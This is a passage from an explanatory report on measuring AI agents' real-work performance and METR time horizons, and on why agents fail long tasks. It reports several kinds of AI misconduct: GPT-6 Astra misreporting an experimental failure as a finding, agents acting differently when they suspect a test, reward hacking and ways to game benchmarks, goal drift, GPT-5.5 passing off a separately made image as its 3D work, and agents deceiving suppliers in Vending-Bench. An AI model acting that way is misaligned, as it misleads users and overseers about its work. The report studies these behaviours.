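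However, the supplier can't just discard the 40 runs in which the model mentioned the test. Those may mostly be the oddest disputes, which might also be the ones where the model had the least reason to break the rule. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the other 60 disputes without writing that down.

A better experiment would present the same dispute twice, once with the telltale details and once with realistic ones. If the agent breaks the rule equally often in both, its suspicion that it is being tested probably isn't affecting its conduct. If the rates differ, the realistic version is the better guide to its behavior in actual use, though a capable model might still recognize it as a test. Such suspicion can also cause harm outside tests, because a model that mistakes a real database for a practice copy may handle it carelessly.

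### Scores on real work

One response to these problems is to give agents work that somebody has paid for and have people judge the results. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects such as 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare each agent's work with what a professional delivered for the same brief. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

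When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two creators. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This is very fast progress, but not all of it up to mid-2026 came from better models. The mid-2026 tests used stronger scaffolds, including a second agent that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Each agent had up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety reasonably wanted to measure what the models could achieve on a real commission, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better scaffolds and possibly larger budgets.

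Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it until it matched human judges on four earlier agents, which had a combined acceptance rate of 3.3%, but it then greatly overrated newer models.

| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the automatic judge |
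|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The scoring formula implies that the judge accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable work. One of that model's projects suggests how. A client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is computer work that agents still do poorly. The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress even though its percentages are wrong.

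The success rate on the index's projects also didn't fall as the human working time rose. Agents finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. This complicates the use of the time horizon, a popular summary of what agents can do, which is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents.

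Freelance projects come with a written brief, while employees often have to work out what their employer wants. Epoch AI has argued for testing agents on tasks that people do regularly in their own jobs. Its researcher Anson Ho began with tasks from his own job, and the agents failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a larger trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the institute's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another.

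The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed that claim.

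The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of those two newer models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, although the two that did best also ranked highest on Epoch's index of general ability.

These results are compatible with 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index because the two tests differ in their tasks and scoring. A project passes the index if it matches one professional's work, but it gets no credit if it falls slightly short. Epoch's trial gives partial credit, but its tasks depend more on judgement and on learning a house style from examples. The trial is also small and limited to one unusual employer, whose staff know the work well and may notice faults that many clients would accept.

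Hong and colleagues removed a task from the trial that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that work. If they keep removing tasks once agents can do them, the average score could stay near 65% for years while agents take over more and more of the institute's work.

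## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

An agent's percentage score on a benchmark depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, and it stops being informative once agents have solved nearly all of them. The *time horizon* instead measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025.

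### Timing people, then testing agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. A program could score all of them. These five give an idea of the range:

| Task | Time a person needs |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer) | 3 seconds |
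| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing stock trades so that it runs 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from having too much influence. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

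They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, recorded every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure finds h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour one reduces an agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

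GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a good worked example. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on from METR's report. These two points determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, so β × ln(137/25) must equal ln 4:

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

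For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes, the curve then gives

p = σ(0.815 × ln(137/480)) = σ(−1.022) ≈ 26%

The same calculation works for any other length.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These figures are smooth partly because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the curve can't bend separately at its two ends. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limits that this keeps the 80% horizon from being a fully independent estimate. If a new version of a model improves only on hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at easy tasks. METR described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the 50% one.

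### Reading the number

Readers often misinterpret METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and one mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a task that takes a person two hours might take an agent half an hour. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. The agent that Feng and colleagues imagined, which does calculations all day without supervision, might have a horizon of only a few minutes.

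For the same reason, many short tasks don't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one in an hour. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault, and only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand the problem.

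A 50% success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could expect rerunning it after a failure to help only on the tasks with mixed results.

Most businesses would want a success rate well above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

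### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The oldest model that Kwa and colleagues tested, GPT-2 from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trusted this trend more than the horizon of any single model. If the tasks of a certain length are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth will stay about the same.

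In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR retested 14 of the models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These changes came mostly from the new tasks and from chance, with a small contribution from new software for running the tests.

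Growth since 2023 looked faster on the new tasks because the measured task lengths tended to rise for newer models and fell for the oldest ones. The last column of this table gives the new doubling times as yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
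| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row changes least because METR could not repeat the tests on the earliest models and reused their old results. The other rows show how much the forecast depends on where the trend line starts. A forecaster who starts the line in 2024 will expect nearly five times as much growth in a year as one who starts it in 2019.

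New models soon became too capable for even the larger collection to measure well. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she judged her forecast much too low.

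She didn't take the 12 hours literally, though, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the collection's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the times for the rest.

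With so little data, choices about the analysis affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR could write longer tasks, but Cotra suspects that a time horizon may stop making sense for work that takes weeks. Several people can't usefully share the work of repairing one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work is easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do. If agents could divide projects this way and keep good enough records, an agent able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might make steady progress on a project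 of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project also benefit from an overall understanding that written records don't capture. Splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

### The November 2026 update

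METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and finds that these are also getting harder to measure. The researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones.

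Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart. METR found the same doubling time for the period since 2023, but seven months for the whole period from 2019.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design a new test for AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored as they might score a colleague's proposal. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar for a passable design is lower than its researchers' standard for a useful one. Either way, models improved within a year, though a research team would hardly rely on them for this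 work. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

No program can quickly check the answers to these tasks, which makes it hard to train models on them by reinforcement learning. It may take months to find out whether a decision, such as which research direction to pursue, was a good one. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the new kinds of test and was not surprised that models fall short on them. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

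This difficulty affects the time horizon because the method needs a clear success or failure from every run and a reliable human time for every task. Two experienced researchers may disagree about whether a proposed test is good, and one may think of a good test in an hour while the other needs a month.

### Whether the trend survives other ways of calculating it

The human times are uncertain even for ordinary tasks, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published nine days after the update, recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. People differ widely in how long they take on the same task, and if METR's testers were all too fast or too slow by a typical amount of that difference, every horizon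 would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to more than eight hours.

The formula shows why a change in human completion times affects the trend much less than the horizons themselves. Suppose an ordinary professional needs c times as long as METR recorded for every task. Each model's horizon then becomes c × h, and its logarithm becomes ln h + ln c. Every point on the logarithmic chart moves up by the same distance, so the line through them keeps its slope.

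METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. In the first study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than the few-second exercises. If someone gives up after six hours, that suggests the task is long, and ignoring the attempt makes it look shorter. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. For example, METR might have had its strongest testers do the hardest tasks. Recorded times for long tasks would then be too short by a larger factor than those for short tasks, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data and has asked METR for it.

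Kwa and colleagues had already come across a similar error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from the people who had labelled its tasks. The horizon seemed to double about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks. The labellers had especially underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made weaker models look worse than they were and exaggerated the growth.

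METR also assumes in its formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the relationship take whatever shape fitted the data best. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

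This weakens some of METR's results more than others. The 50% horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That rise passed through the flat stretch, so some of the fast growth in those years may have come from an easy part of the scale. The flat stretch can't explain the later rise from one hour to twelve. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also falls within the flat stretch, where a small change in success rates could move it a long way.

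Forecasts of the time horizon are uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, and all four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend and projected that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extending the faster trend since 2024 moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026. They considered changes in the trend, and doubts about whether it applies to real work, to be bigger sources of uncertainty than any statistical error.

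A company could also raise its models' horizons without making them more useful in general. METR keeps many of its tasks private, but the paper on *HCAST*, the source of most of them, describes each one. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original collection had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests would have raised a model's score. Time Horizon 1.1 has more tasks, which makes this harder. METR also checks the runs for reward hacking and changes the score when its reviewers confirm a false success.

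### Clean tasks and people new to the job

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, and the agent rarely has to deal with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of equal length, but had improved at about the same rate on both, which suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, though, and METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. METR also found similar exponential growth in fields outside software, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to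 differ by factors of a thousand or more.

The people who were timed on each task were also new to it. They had the same instructions as the agents but lacked the background knowledge an employee builds up. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an experienced employee would take.

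Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of real repairs to METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held everywhere, GPT-5's original 137 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes of work by someone who knew the code well.

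A clerk at the furniture supplier who has handled the hotel's account for years might settle its complaint in ten minutes, while a temporary worker might need an hour to find the right records. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have at best an even chance of settling the complaint, and would save the experienced clerk only ten minutes if it succeeded.

AI companies have begun to publish their models' time horizons on their own staff's work, and these are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what the same models would score on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimates a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's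 central figure of about 12 minutes.

Naam derived the figure of 26.7 hours from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability; METR did not measure it. It is also well beyond 16 hours, the length at which METR considers even its own measurements unreliable. Some of the work inside the companies may also be impossible for anybody. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any length. The ratios of 33 and 133 could therefore be far too high.

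The evidence that a large gap exists is much stronger. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR's experiments with messier tasks, human judges and experienced maintainers all suggest a gap too. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence against METR's finding that performance on messy and clean tasks improved at similar rates, but that finding covers only models from 2025 and earlier, and tasks that a program could score.

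## Why agents fail on long tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and the simplest explanation is that a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Success rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which the agent has an even chance |
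|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks the agent can complete ten times as long.

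### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the work in human time instead. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. It therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive material:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results roughly as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

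GPT-5's results fit the constant-risk model less well, because GPT-5 does worse than predicted on short tasks and better on long ones. Its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, so constant risk predicts an 80% horizon of 137 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 25 minutes. For an eight-hour task, constant risk predicts a 9% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 26%.

One likely reason GPT-5's results depart from the constant-risk curve is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Its all-or-nothing results on many two-hour tasks in METR's tests suggest this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, which fails 10% of them per hour of human work, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 90% per hour. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, it would succeed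 at 25% of two-hour tasks. Instead, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. On half-hour tasks it succeeds at 63%, against a prediction of 71%. Like GPT-5, the agent does worse than predicted on shorter tasks and better on longer ones, even though the risk per hour is constant within each kind of task.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change over time:

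S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

If κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37, which he took to mean that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to give up the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

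However, Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same result. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general version of this objection. If an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is in METR's figures, its logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Estimates for single models are also fragile. Zhao's own fit to METR's original data gives GPT-5 a steeper curve, with an 80% horizon 29% as long as its 50% horizon. That is close to the 32% expected if risk is constant.

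The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For GPT-5, constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while METR's logistic curve gives half a minute. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve can give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, which for GPT-5 would be under two seconds. Hamilton compared his curve with the logistic curve on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven.

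Researchers have to check individual steps to find out what happens within a task. Zhao gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by a coefficient from one list and add a coefficient from the other. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. In one experiment, the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Another experiment traced most of this effect to the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer, but the lists explained only about half of the effect.

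This is arithmetic rather than agent work, and both models are small, but it contradicts the assumption behind pⁿ that a step is equally hard regardless of the task's length.

### Mistakes that stay in the record

Sinha and colleagues studied another way later steps become harder. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first.

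The models also made more mistakes per turn as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. With an error-free record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They argue that it happens because a language model learns to predict what comes next, and another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors.

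An agent's record also contains its earlier mistakes. The coding agent that blamed sales tax for the missing £800 could have kept editing tax rules because tax was already recorded as the cause. Using other researchers' notes on failed runs, Sinha and colleagues estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on judgements about why runs failed, so they are much less certain than the results of the dictionary experiment.

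Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did far better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training rewards getting the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. The models' reasoning also didn't refer to their previous answers. In a test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while several large models that answered directly could do no more than six.

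### Limited memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. On a long run, the scaffold may have to drop or summarise older parts of the record. If a summary includes the hotel's return of damaged chairs but omits that there were 60, the furniture supplier's agent must look up the number again or guess.

Scaffolds often let agents keep notes, but the agents also have to read them. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of the record, so Backlund and Petersson gave it a notepad and two searchable databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread one, though writing them may have helped it think.

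Most of these businesses probably didn't fail because of limited memory. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the context window filled up and when a run went wrong. Zhao's 144 extra tokens also worsened performance in a prompt far shorter than the model could read.

Shortening the record can even help. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it lasted longer before failing because it saw fewer of its own mistakes. But their task was well suited to this, since the latest total was all the model needed from the record. An agent settling a dispute, for example, may need an email it read 200 steps earlier.

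### Drift from the original goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently while gradually ceasing to pursue the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this *goal drift* in a simulated investment fund. They told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and made sure that no investment served both goals. Emails and news articles then pressed the agent towards the other goal without ever instructing it to switch. The drift score is

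drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its goal when nobody is pressing it, and φ_e is the share when somebody is. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, and to ignore the other completely, reduced drift significantly.

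That wording was not enough to prevent drift in a second experiment, in which the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought shares in the cleaner companies after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were generally worse at selling the shares they already held in polluting companies than at buying shares in cleaner ones.

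Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, the agents became more likely to keep producing nonsense, especially the models that had drifted most before. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as they do in self-conditioning, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

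Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models did better, though not always, and only GPT-5.1 kept to the goal consistently across the experiments. This matters for any product that passes a job from one model to another partway through.

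Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently once the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. This clarification made little difference to most other models.

### When to stop and when to ask

Nobody tells an agent working alone that it has finished, or that it has misunderstood something. In the shortest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Vending-Bench runs, the agent thought an order had arrived when it was still on its way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also believed the simulation would end after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days in a row without being able to pay the daily fee. It announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

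Waiting for the delivery would probably have solved the problem. The agent tried to ask for help, but from a support team that didn't exist, so the run doesn't show whether it would have asked a real manager sensibly.

Other agents kept going without doing anything useful. OpenAI's o3-mini spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next day. On average, GPT-4o stopped making sales about halfway through its runs, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped after 16%. None of these agents failed because of a single difficult decision, since ordering snacks and setting prices are easy for a model to do once.

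### Running a shop, in simulation and for real

Backlund and Petersson designed their test to be hard only because of its length. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses around 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

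| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| A person | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average is well above the person's, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Each model had five runs, while the human figure comes from one five-hour attempt by one person, so the table can't show how much people vary.

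Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has since replaced this test. The new version, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the account at the end. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. The newer Opus 5.5 made only $9,235.

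These agents can keep a business going for far longer than the models of early 2025 could. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though no person has achieved this in the test. The final balance also depends on more than an agent's ability to stay on course, because Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. It is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well or badly, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores different parts of the business at each site and tracks how they change over time.

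Real shops have been harder for agents to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it could take notes, search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. Anthropic concluded that it came close to success but failed in curious ways.

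Andon Labs, which set up that shop with Anthropic, had installed seven real machines in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. It later gave agents larger businesses to run, with mixed results. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives an upbeat account of a Stockholm café where an agent called Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) describes a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast when a reporter visited.

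In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' newest trial, agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. By December 2026, eight of the businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes at short notice, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, and the trial had no human-run businesses for comparison. The losses may therefore come from bad ideas or a difficult market as much as from any weakness on long tasks.

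### What checking, repair and retraining have improved

The formula pⁿ assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake, but repair could let it complete much longer tasks. If an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a check catches nine out of ten of its errors in time to fix them, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%. It then has an even chance of completing a 693-step task, rather than a 69-step one, but only if the check itself is reliable.

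Asking a model to check its own work often helps little. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and told them to verify it before each addition. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Having Gemma 3 answer several times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly. Software tests are a better check because running them doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic or memory of what it did.

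Restarting from a result known to be correct worked much better in Zhao's experiment. When the model received the correct value after step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. The restart also removed the model's earlier reasoning and half of the lists, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes lowered the error rate.

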